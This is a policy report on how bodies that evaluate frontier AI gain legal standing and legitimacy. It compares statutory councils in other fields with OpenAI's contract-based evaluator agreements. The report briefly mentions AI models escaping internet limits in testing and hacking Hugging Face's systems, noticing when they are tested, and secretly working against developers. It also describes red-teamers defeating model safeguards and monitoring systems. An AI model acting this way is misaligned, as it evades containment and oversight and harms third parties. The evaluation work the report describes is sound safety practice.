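# Legal standing and legitimacy of multi-stakeholder bodies that evaluate frontier AI systems

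## What these bodies do and what legal standing means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the state of the art. Laws and bills set their own thresholds, often based on the computation used in training or the developer's revenue. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and do most of the safety testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps the 519 evaluations in 75 system cards (the documents developers publish alongside a model to describe its behaviour and risks) and reports that 68 per cent were internal.

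Here, "evaluator" means any outside organisation that tests a model or audits its developer's safeguards. Some evaluators are government offices, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and others are private, such as the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Governments, developers and researchers are also setting up or proposing multi-stakeholder bodies, whose governing seats are divided among government, industry, independent experts and civil society. Most of these organisations have little or no legal power.

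Events in 2026 drew attention to that gap. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that the White House then briefly considered having the government review such models before release, but the June executive order only set up a framework for companies that volunteer early access. Also in June, the government used an export-control directive to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and a second model, Fable. In July, OpenAI's models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. When OpenAI named its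 first four evaluators in November, many researchers said the access fell far short of the promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists five measures on outside evaluation that four US states enacted during the year, and three further proposals. One of the five enacted measures only commissions a study.

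### From testing to sanctions

Evaluators test a model for dangerous capabilities by setting it tasks that show whether it could do serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The AI Security Institute, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, describes its evaluations as attempts to measure capabilities that may pose risks. Testers also use red-teaming, in which they try to get past a model's safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

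The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and models have begun to recognise when someone is testing them. Anyone who wants to attach legal consequences to a test result has to account for these problems.

An audit covers the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation running it. Their frontier AI audit combines the two and depends on deep access to non-public information. In an early exercise close to this, one METR staff member spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for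 Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the work found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Auditors need criteria to audit against, and setting standards provides them. The standards specify which test methods are acceptable, what a report must contain, how to treat uncertainty, and how strong a safeguard has to be. Without such standards, an auditor can still check whether a company follows its own safety policy, but the company decided what that policy requires.

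Certifying means formally stating that a model or a company meets a standard. A certificate for an AI model goes out of date quickly. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to cover one version of a system in one defined use, with a new review after any update, and they put the average gap between releases at leading developers at about two months. The last function is sanctioning, which means withdrawing a certificate, imposing a fine, or delaying or blocking a release.

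These functions differ in how coercive they are. A developer can read a test report and change nothing. A standard binds nobody until a law, a contract or an insurer requires compliance with it, and a certificate becomes coercive when a company needs one to sell its product or to get protection from lawsuits. Only a sanction is coercive by itself. But the law can change how coercive any of these functions is. If a statute forbids the release of systems that score above a certain level, for example, a test result can determine whether a developer may release its system.

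A body may have one of these functions or all of them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists both tests of models and reviews of developers' own risk assessments, but METR has no power to impose anything based on either. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, reviews the results of a drug company's trials and then decides whether the drug is safe enough for the public.

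Kalkar and colleagues, who work in the evaluation field themselves, argue for dividing the work so that lawmakers and standards bodies write the rules, evaluators apply them, and a separate body oversees the evaluators. Evaluators' findings would be "evidence, not verdicts", which regulators, courts and insurers would then act on. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also describes outside evaluations as a source of additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. Dividing the work guards against an evaluator judging its own case, but a finding then has no effect unless somebody else has the power and the will to act on it. Kalkar and colleagues concede that many of the bodies in their scheme do not yet exist or have no mandate for the job.

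### Legal standing in five questions

Legal standing here means a body's position and powers in law. Lawyers often use "standing" for the right to bring a lawsuit, which in most courts depends on whether the plaintiff has a sufficient stake in the dispute. A charity might well have the right to sue a developer over some harm but no right to inspect the developer's models. Five questions help clarify a body's legal standing.

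1. What act created the body? It may be a statute, an executive order, a contract or a company's announcement, and whoever made the act can usually unmake it.
2. Who sits on it, and who appoints them? A civil-society seat is worth less if the industry picks the person who fills it.
3. What may it demand? Access to models, documents, interviews with staff and enough time to use them are the usual items.
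4. What does its finding do in law? Possibly nothing. It may also count as evidence, trigger a duty to respond, or stop a release.
5. Who can overturn the finding? The answer may be a court, a supervising agency or an appeals panel. If the finding binds nobody, the developer can simply ignore it.

Under OpenAI's November agreements, Apollo Research, one of the four evaluators, is to work inside the company for four months. OpenAI may withhold information from it on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and selects the staff it can speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI said in a statement to NPR, whose report Boise State Public Radio carried, that assessors can ask to speak to others.) An evaluator in this position cannot demand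 terms and has to negotiate them. That explains the open letter that more than 100 people signed in September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks companies to give evaluators full editorial control and never to make payment depend on what they find. By contrast, Charnock and colleagues point to nuclear power and banking, where federal law provides a basis for on-site inspection.

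The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) provides some evidence on the legal effect of findings. The researchers reviewed 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and extracted 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response that the company credited to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form and took binding action in one case.

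The 86 per cent figure may be inaccurate, because a company that quietly fixed a flaw without crediting anyone counts as not having responded. The count of one for binding government action is probably more reliable, because such action is much harder to take quietly.

### Foundations in law, from contract to public agency

An evaluation body can rest on any of eight foundations. They run roughly from the least public power to the most.

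- Contract: a developer lets an evaluator in on terms that bind only the two of them.
- Voluntary pledge: developers promise in public to accept assessment, as six technology companies did in the White House Accord of September 2026, and nobody can enforce the promise in court.
- Executive order: a president directs government offices to act within their existing powers, and a successor can revoke the order.
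- Designation: a government recognises an evaluator as qualified, as California's SB 813 provides, without obliging anyone to use it.
- Licensing: only evaluators with official permission may perform an assessment that the law requires, which is the design of the proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act.
- Supervised rule-making: a private self-regulatory organisation writes and enforces rules for its industry under an agency that can approve, change or overturn them, the model behind proposals for an AI version of FINRA, which polices US stockbrokers.
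- Statutory council: a legislature creates a body in which public officials and private members vote together on decisions that have legal effect.
- Public agency: officials hold the power themselves, as at the FDA.

Pledges rank above contracts at the bottom of this order because a pledge can cover a whole industry and governments can hold companies to it politically, whereas a contract concerns only its parties. This placement is debatable, since courts will enforce a contract but usually not a pledge, and ranking by enforceability in court would reverse the two.

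Evaluation bodies often have more than one basis for their work. The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began as the AI Safety Institute. Christina Knight told Lawfare that the institute came out of President Biden's executive order on AI, although the order did not directly mention it. CAISI's access to models comes from agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, under which it tests them before release. OpenAI's four evaluators likewise work under contracts, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as linking those contracts to its commitments under the Accord.

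A law can also require developers to undergo evaluation without giving any particular evaluator special status. Illinois did this in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to retain an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must be competent and financially independent, but the act names no authority to decide who qualifies. California instead gave evaluators official recognition without requiring developers to hire them.

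### Legality and the two senses of legitimacy

A body acts legally if valid law gives it its powers and it stays within them. Its legitimacy is a further question, and the word has two senses. In the normative sense, a body is legitimate if it has a right to have its decisions accepted. Different theories base that right on consent, expertise, fair procedure or good results. In the sociological sense, a body is legitimate if people actually accept its decisions.

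Suppose a legislature passes a valid statute that creates a board to approve AI models and gives every seat to the companies that build them. The board's approvals are lawful, and the public may accept them for years as long as nothing goes badly wrong. But it is hard to see why anyone ought to defer to the board, because its members judge their own products and the people who bear the risk have no say. A university laboratory that has no legal powers but publishes careful, honest tests has a much better claim to be heard. Still, nobody is legally required to act on its results, and the public may ignore them if it has come to distrust universities.

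Opinion polls are relevant only to legitimacy in the sociological sense. Kalkar and colleagues cite a finding that 67 per cent of Americans have a positive impression of independent verification organizations, meaning private evaluators that a government has designated or licensed. The figure comes from Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, and it measures approval of the concept rather than acceptance of such bodies' decisions, which few people can have encountered.

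### A finding one week before release

In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a model that can find and exploit flaws in the software of hospitals and power stations. The developer has trained the model to refuse requests to do this and has added a filter to catch any that it doesn't refuse. A week before the release, an outside evaluator gets past both safeguards and concludes that they are inadequate. The developer disagrees, arguing that no ordinary attacker could use the evaluator's methods, that a better filter will be ready in a month, and that a rival will release a similar model in the meantime.

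The timing is realistic. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators who get days instead of weeks before a release, often with limited usage through a single connection shared with other testers. These limits also give the developer's objection some merit, because a hurried conclusion based on limited attempts may be wrong, and holding back a safe model has drawbacks too.

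Evaluators already faced a version of this problem in 2023 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interviewer asked how an evaluator would decide that a model was too dangerous and tell a lab that it could not release it. The interviewee replied that the details were still under discussion, and that the provisional threshold was whether a model could plausibly replicate itself if no human resisted. An evaluator can use such a threshold to decide when to object, but the threshold does not give the evaluator the right to publish the objection, ensure that any official hears of it before the release date, or require the developer to wait while somebody decides who is right.

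## Councils in which public and private members decide together by law

A legislature can give a mixed body the powers that the evaluator in this example lacks, including the right to present its finding to officials, who must answer by a deadline. Several countries have done this in fields where officials depend on the knowledge and cooperation of the people they regulate. The resulting shared-decision council is usually a statutory council, as described above, but can also be based on a decree.

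The founders of such a council have to answer the five questions above and also decide how members are nominated and how they vote. Holding a majority of the seats gives a group little power if a minister can ignore the vote, though arguments about these bodies tend to focus on the seats.

US fishery councils and Germany's Federal Joint Committee operate under statutes, and Brazil's Internet Steering Committee operates under a presidential decree. Among the national groups that run the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, Nigeria's operates under a statute, while the US group had only an advisory charter.

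### Fishery councils in the United States

In 1976 Congress passed the Magnuson-Stevens Act, which created eight regional councils to manage fishing in federal waters, up to 200 nautical miles offshore. The seat numbers in the U.S. Code's *Regional Fishery Management Councils* add up to 114 votes. The states' chief marine fisheries officials hold 34 of these, one for each state on each council (a few states sit on two). Regional directors of the National Marine Fisheries Service hold eight, and the Secretary of Commerce appoints the other 72 voting members.

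Governors nominate at least three people for each vacancy after consulting commercial and recreational fishing interests, and the Secretary must choose from their lists or send back any list that contains an unqualified name. Tribal governments submit the list for one seat on the Pacific council. Members serve three-year terms and can serve at most three in a row. The Secretary can remove them only for cause, either after two-thirds of the council recommends it or after a member is found, following a hearing, to have broken the rules on financial interests. About a third of the appointed seats come up each year. In June 2026 the Secretary filled 22 of them, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Department of Commerce Announces 2026 Appointments to the Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2026).

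The Act requires the Secretary to balance commercial and recreational fishing as far as practicable. It reserves no seats for scientists, environmental groups or consumers. NOAA Fisheries' *2023 Report to Congress on the Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2024) lists 28 commercial members, 28 recreational members and 16 others among the 72. Each council votes separately, however, and commercial members held six of the 11 votes on the North Pacific council in 2023, enough to win any vote on which they agreed.

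Congress knew that members would be regulating their own trade, and instead of excluding them it required appointed members to publish their financial interests. They lose their vote on a decision only if it would bring them a disproportionate gain or loss, which under the regulations requires an interest of more than 10 per cent in the harvest, the processing or marketing, or the vessels concerned. A member who can't vote may still take part in the debate.

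NOAA Fisheries reported a single recusal by a council member in 2023. He owned a company with a federal contract to collect catch data, and his recusal did not depend on the 10 per cent test. Government lawyers examined ten decisions of the North Pacific council that year and found that no member had to step aside. These figures may mean that conflicts are rare, or that the threshold is too high to identify them. In a fishery with hundreds of boats, a member can own far less than a tenth of the fleet and still have a large financial stake in a decision.

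A stronger check on each council is the scientific and statistical committee it appoints, made up of government employees, academics and independent experts. Most of the committee's advice is not binding, but under amendments that became law in 2007, a council may not set an annual catch limit above the level recommended by its committee or an equivalent peer review. The council decides how to divide the catch within that limit.

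A council's vote becomes a federal rule in the following steps, most of them laid down in the U.S. Code's *Action by Secretary*.

1. The council holds public hearings and adopts a fishery management plan by a majority of the members present and voting.
2. It sends the plan to the Secretary, who has five days to begin a legal review and publish a notice.
3. The public has 60 days to comment.
4. The Secretary then has 30 days to approve the plan, approve part of it or disapprove it. A disapproval has to identify the law that the plan conflicts with and recommend how to fix it. If the Secretary doesn't respond in time, the plan takes effect as if approved.
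5. The council also drafts regulations to carry out the plan. The Secretary has 15 days to check them against the plan and the law, publishes them for 15 to 60 days of comment, and issues the final version within another 30 days. The Secretary has to consult the council before revising them and explain any differences in public.

Opponents can go to court afterwards, but they must file within 30 days of publication, under a provision quoted in an appeals court opinion on FindLaw. The judges in another case on FindLaw called this regulatory framework "unusual".

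Every plan must go to the Secretary before it takes effect, so the council can't make law alone. The Secretary can't reject a plan simply because a different one would be better policy. But the Act's ten national standards for fishery management use broad terms such as "fair and equitable", and a Secretary determined to reject a plan could probably find a conflict with one of them.

If a council fails to produce a needed plan, or refuses to revise a rejected one, the Secretary may write it. The council has two years to write a plan for an overfished stock, after which the Secretary has nine months to write one. But the Secretary may not restrict who can enter a fishery unless a majority of the council agrees, and may not repeal a plan without the agreement of three-quarters of the council. These blocking powers are constitutionally doubtful after *Lofstad v. Raimondo*, a 2024 appeals court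 ruling on how members take office. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2026) describes one repeal, in which the Gulf council voted to end its stone crab plan in 2010 and the federal agency removed the rules the following year.

The deadlines protect the councils less than one would expect. In December 2025 the chairs and executive directors of all eight wrote to the Secretary as the Council Coordination Committee (2025), asking for timely review and warning that delays were harming fisheries and eroding confidence in the process. The letter doesn't explain how delay is possible when silence counts as approval. One likely reason is that the default covers plans and amendments but not regulations, which are what fishers have to obey.

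The executive branch can also shape what the councils work on. An April 2025 executive order required them to recommend priorities for action. After considering their input, the agency sent them its own guidance in July 2026, which NOAA Fisheries' *Announcing Scoping for Potential Permit Stacking in the Atlantic Sea Scallop Fishery* (2026) describes as "a clear roadmap of actions".

The results are respectable for a system that gives regulated businesses so many votes. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2023, 6 per cent of the stocks with a known status were subject to overfishing and 18 per cent were overfished, while 50 stocks had recovered. The councils' share of the credit is unclear, because the scientific ceiling on catches and the statutory deadlines for rebuilding stocks constrain their decisions.

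### Germany's Federal Joint Committee

Germany's statutory health insurance covers roughly nine in ten residents, and the Federal Joint Committee (Gemeinsamer Bundesausschuss, or G-BA) decides which treatments it pays for. According to betanet's *Gemeinsamer Bundesausschuss*, the committee does this by issuing directives that spell out the general rule in Book V of the Social Code that care must be sufficient, appropriate and economical, and must not exceed what is necessary.

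Book V made the G-BA a legal person under public law. According to its rules of procedure, the *Geschäftsordnung* (2021), the national associations of insurance doctors, insurance dentists, hospitals and health insurers form the G-BA. No government official votes, so it fits the definition of a shared-decision council only loosely. Its public element comes from the doctors', dentists' and insurers' associations, which are public-law corporations, while the hospital federation is a private association.

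The committee has 13 votes. *Zusammensetzung des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses*, a chart from bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, shows five for the insurers, five for the providers (two for doctors, two for hospitals and one for dentists) and three for impartial members, one of whom chairs the committee. If the insurers' and providers' organisations can't agree on the impartial members, the health ministry appoints them. The health committee of the German parliament can reject an agreed candidate by a two-thirds majority after a hearing.

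Decisions normally need seven votes, so when the insurers and the providers vote as opposing blocs, either side needs the support of two of the three impartial members. Withdrawing a treatment from insurance coverage takes nine votes if the decision affects more than one part of the health system.

Up to five patient representatives also attend. They may take part in the discussion and file motions, but the legislature deliberately gave them no vote. Before the 2003 reform admitted these representatives, patient organisations could only submit written statements, while insurers and providers each claimed to represent patients' interests (Köster, 2013).

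In a 2023 paper published by BAG Selbsthilfe, a federation of self-help organisations, the representatives rejected a veto. They argued that it would only delay decisions, because the balance of power on the committee would stay the same. They asked first for practical support, so that volunteers could make full use of their right to file motions and later use a vote. This is a useful warning for anyone designing a civil-society seat, since the volunteers on this committee face full-time specialists from the insurers and hospitals.

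The directives bind insurers, doctors, hospitals and patients. Heberlein (2013), in *Gemeinsamer Bundesausschuss und Patientenvertretung*, connects this with a change in the case law. Since a 1993 decision of the Federal Social Court, judges have treated the benefits promised in the Social Code as framework rights only, so the directives determine what a patient receives. Heberlein doubts that the statute's vague wording required this change, because lawyers had always applied vague terms to particular cases.

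Outside hospitals, the insurance doesn't pay for a new method until the G-BA has approved it, while in hospitals it generally pays until the G-BA has excluded the method. For new drugs, the manufacturer has to submit a dossier of evidence when the drug comes onto the market, and if it doesn't, the law treats the drug's added benefit as unproven. The G-BA thus has little need to force a company to hand over documents, because withholding them weakens the company's own case.

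The G-BA submits every directive to the Federal Ministry of Health, which ordinarily has two months to object. If the G-BA doesn't deal with the objection in time, the ministry can issue the directive itself. But the Federal Social Court ruled in 2009 that the ministry may object only on legal grounds and may not substitute its own view of good health policy.

That ruling protects the committee's independence but intensifies the dispute over its legitimacy. Under German constitutional law, anyone who exercises public power must derive it from the people, normally through a chain of appointments and instructions from voters to parliament, to a minister and then to the official. Associations of insurers, doctors and hospitals choose most of the G-BA's voting members, and the minister can't tell those members how to vote. Critics conclude that the committee makes binding rules for patients who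 never authorised it.

Defenders reply that parliament created the committee, defined its tasks and can change them at any time. They can also cite a 2002 decision on two water associations, in which the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that self-governing bodies outside the normal chain of command may make binding decisions, as long as a statute defines their powers clearly enough and officials supervise them. But self-government usually means that people make rules for themselves, whereas much of what the G-BA decides affects patients.

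The Federal Constitutional Court considered the G-BA's legitimacy on 10 November 2015 but did not settle the question. A woman with a bladder disease had complained that her insurer would not pay for a medical product that was missing from the G-BA's list. The court dismissed her complaint as inadmissible because she had raised general doubts about the committee without showing in detail why it lacked legitimacy for this particular rule. It added that such general doubts were serious. The judges suggested that the G-BA might have enough legitimacy for a directive that slightly affects people who helped to make it, but too little for one that deeply affects people who had no part in it. Much would depend on how closely the statute guides the decision.

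The passage is an aside and struck nothing down. It is useful because it proposes a test for assessing a council's authority rule by rule, rather than approving or condemning the whole institution. Under that test, a council could have the authority to set reporting formats for its own members but not to decide what risks people outside it must bear.

### Brazil's Internet Steering Committee

The Internet Steering Committee (Comitê Gestor da Internet no Brasil, or CGI.br) sets guidelines for developing the internet in Brazil and managing .br addresses. Ministers created it by ordinance on 31 May 1995, and a presidential decree changed the ordinance in 2003 (Santos, 2019, *CGI.br e a governança da Internet no Brasil*), both without the participation of Congress.

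Ministers originally picked the members. In April 2003 they told the committee, in an ordinance (Casa Civil's *Portaria 739*), to propose a new model of governance by 25 May. The Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 4.829, de 3 de setembro de 2003* (2003) set out the new model that September. It gives the government a minority of the 21 seats, with nine members. The other twelve are four from business, four from non-profit organisations, three from the scientific community and one internet expert.

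The business, non-profit and scientific sectors elect their own representatives. Ministers sign the appointments, but they base them on the sectors' elections, as Casa Civil's *Portaria Interministerial nº 453, de 14 de setembro de 2004* (2004) shows. By contrast, private members of the US fishery councils need approval from a governor and then from the Secretary.

Elections raise the problem of deciding which organisations may vote. A submission to a public consultation run by CGI.br asked for minimum transparency standards for organisations in the electoral colleges, to stop anyone from setting up front organisations to capture seats.

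The committee's decisions are guidelines, and it can't fine anyone who ignores them. Its practical influence comes from its link to NIC.br, the non-profit organisation that registers .br addresses. Anyone who wants a .br address must accept NIC.br's terms.

Like a US executive order, the decree lasts only as long as presidents want it to. Its first article states that the committee "is created", but the constitutional power it cites, the president's power to organise the federal administration, doesn't extend to creating or abolishing public bodies.

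Congress strengthened CGI.br's legal position, largely unintentionally, by mentioning it in the Marco Civil da Internet, a 2014 statute on the rights and duties of internet users and providers. The statute requires the president to hear the committee before regulating exceptions to net neutrality and calls for its participation in managing the internet, but it doesn't create the committee or say who sits on it. In April 2019, President Bolsonaro issued a decree abolishing many councils that rested on decrees and lesser acts. In June, the Supreme Federal Court held in an interim ruling that he could not abolish by decree any council that a statute mentions, and CGI.br remained in place.

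A mention in statute protects the committee's existence much better than its composition, because a later president could still change the number of seats or the method of election by decree. The list of seats can also go out of date through neglect. This had evidently happened by December 2020, when ministers appointed members to represent a development ministry that no longer existed (Ministério da Ciência, Tecnologia e Inovações, *Portaria Interministerial nº 4.183, de 3 de dezembro de 2020*, 2020).

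### Two foundations for the same transparency group

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) is an international standard under which companies publish what they pay for oil, gas and minerals and governments publish what they receive. Each participating country sets up a multi-stakeholder group of government, company and civil-society members to oversee the work. The standard lets each country choose its group's legal form, so the legal basis of these groups can differ widely between countries.

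Under Nigeria's NEITI Act of 2007, the governing board has up to 15 members, including people from companies, trade unions and civil society, and the president appoints all of them. The board hires independent auditors, and companies have to give them accurate records. A company that refuses or lies commits an offence with a minimum fine of 30 million naira. The president may also suspend or revoke the company's licence on the board's recommendation.

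The Nigerian body has outlasted four changes of president, but the Act has done less to protect its independence, because the president can choose every board member, even though abolishing the board requires the legislature. The penalties also depend on prosecutors and the president, who may have reasons not to confront an oil company.

The Department of the Interior set up the US group in 2012 as an advisory committee. The Federal Advisory Committee Act limits such committees to giving advice unless another law provides otherwise. (Congress exempted the fishery councils from the act.) The group helped produce two reports on federal income from mining and drilling. It couldn't compel companies to take part, and many declined to publish their income tax payments. In November 2017 the government withdrew from the EITI as an implementing country, saying the standard didn't fit US law. The withdrawal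 ended the group's work and required no vote in Congress.

The statute probably made some difference, but Nigeria also had stronger reasons to stay, since membership helped its standing with lenders and investors. In the United States, the Interior Department already published much of the data and could keep doing so without the group. A US statute would have forced a public fight over withdrawal but might not have changed the result.

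### The councils compared

| Body | Founding act | Members and who appoints them | What it may demand | Legal effect of a decision | Who can overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fishery councils | Statute, 1976 | 42 state and federal officials; 72 members whom the Secretary picks, mostly from governors' lists | Little directly, but its plans specify the data that fishers send to the Secretary | A plan takes effect on approval or after the Secretary's silence; regulations follow | The Secretary, on legal grounds; courts |
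| G-BA, Germany | Statute (Book V) | Five insurer votes, five provider votes, three impartial members; patients attend without a vote | Dossiers from makers of new drugs, who lose out if they submit none | Directives bind insurers, providers and patients | The health ministry, on legal grounds; courts |
| CGI.br, Brazil | Ordinance, 1995; decree, 2003; later mention in statute | Nine government members, 11 whom the sectors elect, one expert | Nothing by compulsion | Guidelines, which have practical force through the .br registry | The president, by new decree; courts |
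| EITI group, Nigeria | Statute, 2007 | Up to 15 members, all appointed by the president | Company records, on pain of a fine | Audits, and recommendations on licences | The president decides on licences; courts decide on offences |
| EITI group, United States (2012–2017) | Advisory charter | Government, industry and civil-society members appointed by the Interior Secretary | Nothing by compulsion | Advice | The Interior Secretary could ignore it |

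A body's founding act mainly affects how easily a government can abolish it. The act has less effect on the body's power, since Nigeria's statutory board mostly makes recommendations, while Brazil's committee, CGI.br, has real influence over a working registry. A strong legal foundation doesn't guarantee independence either, as CGI.br has the weakest foundation of the four surviving bodies, but its private members owe the least to the government.

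### The finding, put before a council

Suppose Congress had created an AI council like the fishery councils before the developer in the hypothetical case prepared to release its model. State and federal officials sit on it with members from developers, hospitals, power companies and universities. The evaluator who got past the safeguards reports to the council's scientific committee.

If the statute copied the rule on catch limits, the council could not accept weaker safeguards than the committee recommends. Experts would then judge the developer's objection that no ordinary attacker could use the evaluator's methods, and they would give no weight to its argument about a rival's release. This would be considerably better than a private conversation between the evaluator and the company. But it works only if the committee can express its advice as a limit, and nobody has a measure of safeguards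 as simple as the weight of fish caught.

The finding would also arrive too late for an ordinary meeting. Except for emergency action, a fishery council may not add a matter for decision to its agenda within 14 days of a meeting, and the evaluator has seven days. Even if the council voted at once, the notice, comment and review periods for a plan could take 95 days. Kalkar and colleagues report a new release every two months, so the model's successor might be out before the rule is.

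Under the emergency provisions of *United States Code · Title 16*, the Secretary must issue emergency rules if a fishery council requests them unanimously, and "may" issue them if the vote is less than unanimous. The rules last up to 180 days before any extension. On an AI council with the same procedure, one developer's vote against a request would make the Secretary's action optional. The Secretary can also act without a request, so the government could still respond after a divided vote, but the decision would then rest with one political appointee in the week before a commercial launch.

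The 10 per cent rule on financial interests seldom removes a vote in a fishery with many boats, but it would have a larger effect on a council for frontier AI. Only a few companies build frontier models, and almost any of them would have more than a tenth of the market, so their representatives could speak but not vote on most important questions. Some people would welcome a council in which officials and outsiders decide and industry only advises, but companies might be less willing to cooperate with it.

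If a council followed the G-BA pattern, the outcome would depend on whether a release needed approval or could go ahead unless the council stopped it. Under the rule for new treatments outside hospitals, the developer could not release the model until the council had approved it. The evaluator's finding would go into the file, and the release would be delayed by the month the developer needs for a better filter. Under the rule for hospitals, the release would go ahead unless seven of 13 members voted to stop it, so the developer would benefit from any delay in the council's decision.

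An AI version would also need a counterpart to the health insurers, who pay for treatments and so have the motive and the staff to challenge what doctors and hospitals propose. Hospitals and power stations would suffer from an AI-enabled attack, but they don't buy every model that could be used against them and have no specialists to argue about its safeguards. Liability insurers might be better placed if they came to cover such losses on a large scale. Without such an opponent, the impartial members would have to find the weaknesses in the developer's case themselves.

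Under the German Constitutional Court's 2015 test, the statute would have to guide the council closely, for instance by stating what level of risk is too high, because a decision to allow the release would deeply affect patients and electricity customers who have no seat on the council. Such a rule would also help with the timing. If the council had voted months earlier on how well a safeguard must withstand attack, the evaluator would need to show in the final week only that this model's safeguards did not meet that standard.

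## AI evaluators that work by contract and voluntary pledge

Four outside evaluators made agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, when no council had voted on such a standard. An evaluator without statutory powers has only the rights that everyone has and those that a developer grants. Anyone may test a publicly sold model within its terms of use and publish the results. An evaluator needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, read training records or question staff, and the developer can attach conditions.

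### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access on 12 September. Ten days later the company published a list of what it wanted from them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, counts four areas to test and seven principles in it, one of which gives developers time to fix problems before the findings are published. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the evaluators and sets out protocols on matters such as scope, disputes, conversations with staff and publication.

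Each evaluator examines a different subject. Apollo is sending six people to examine whether models secretly work against their developers. They will test four claims: that training didn't encourage such behaviour, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo may see code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI.

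METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for desired results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI were still negotiating the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring. Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that this looks like contract work for OpenAI. He also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is a large part of what an auditor would do.

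Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement that gives Transluce staff six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. OpenAI must approve each person and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The staff can use a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI, and read the models' raw chains of thought, the working text a model produces before its answer. They can request further access, which OpenAI may refuse. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs, and it states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

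A contract is enforceable in court, but these terms leave Transluce with little to enforce. The agreement lets OpenAI refuse further access, so refusing would not be a breach. If OpenAI did breach the agreement, Transluce would struggle to show a financial loss, which is what courts normally compensate. But if an evaluator disclosed OpenAI's secrets, OpenAI could claim damages and ask a judge to prohibit further disclosure. The contract therefore probably protects the developer's information better than the evaluator's access.

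Disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. All of these people belong to OpenAI or the foundation that controls it, but the committee can halt a release under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025.

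### What follows from an adverse finding

None of the terms Transluce lists requires OpenAI to fix a flaw or delay a release. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. The board committee receives the full version, so a serious finding about such a model would reach people who can act on it, but not customers, officials or rival experts.

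Apollo's somewhat different terms let OpenAI request the removal of evidence because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Infobae points out that outsiders may still be unable to check how Apollo reached its conclusions.

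In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. They could not decide on their own to disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary. The November terms improve on this, because Apollo and Transluce can at least say when redactions weaken their reports.

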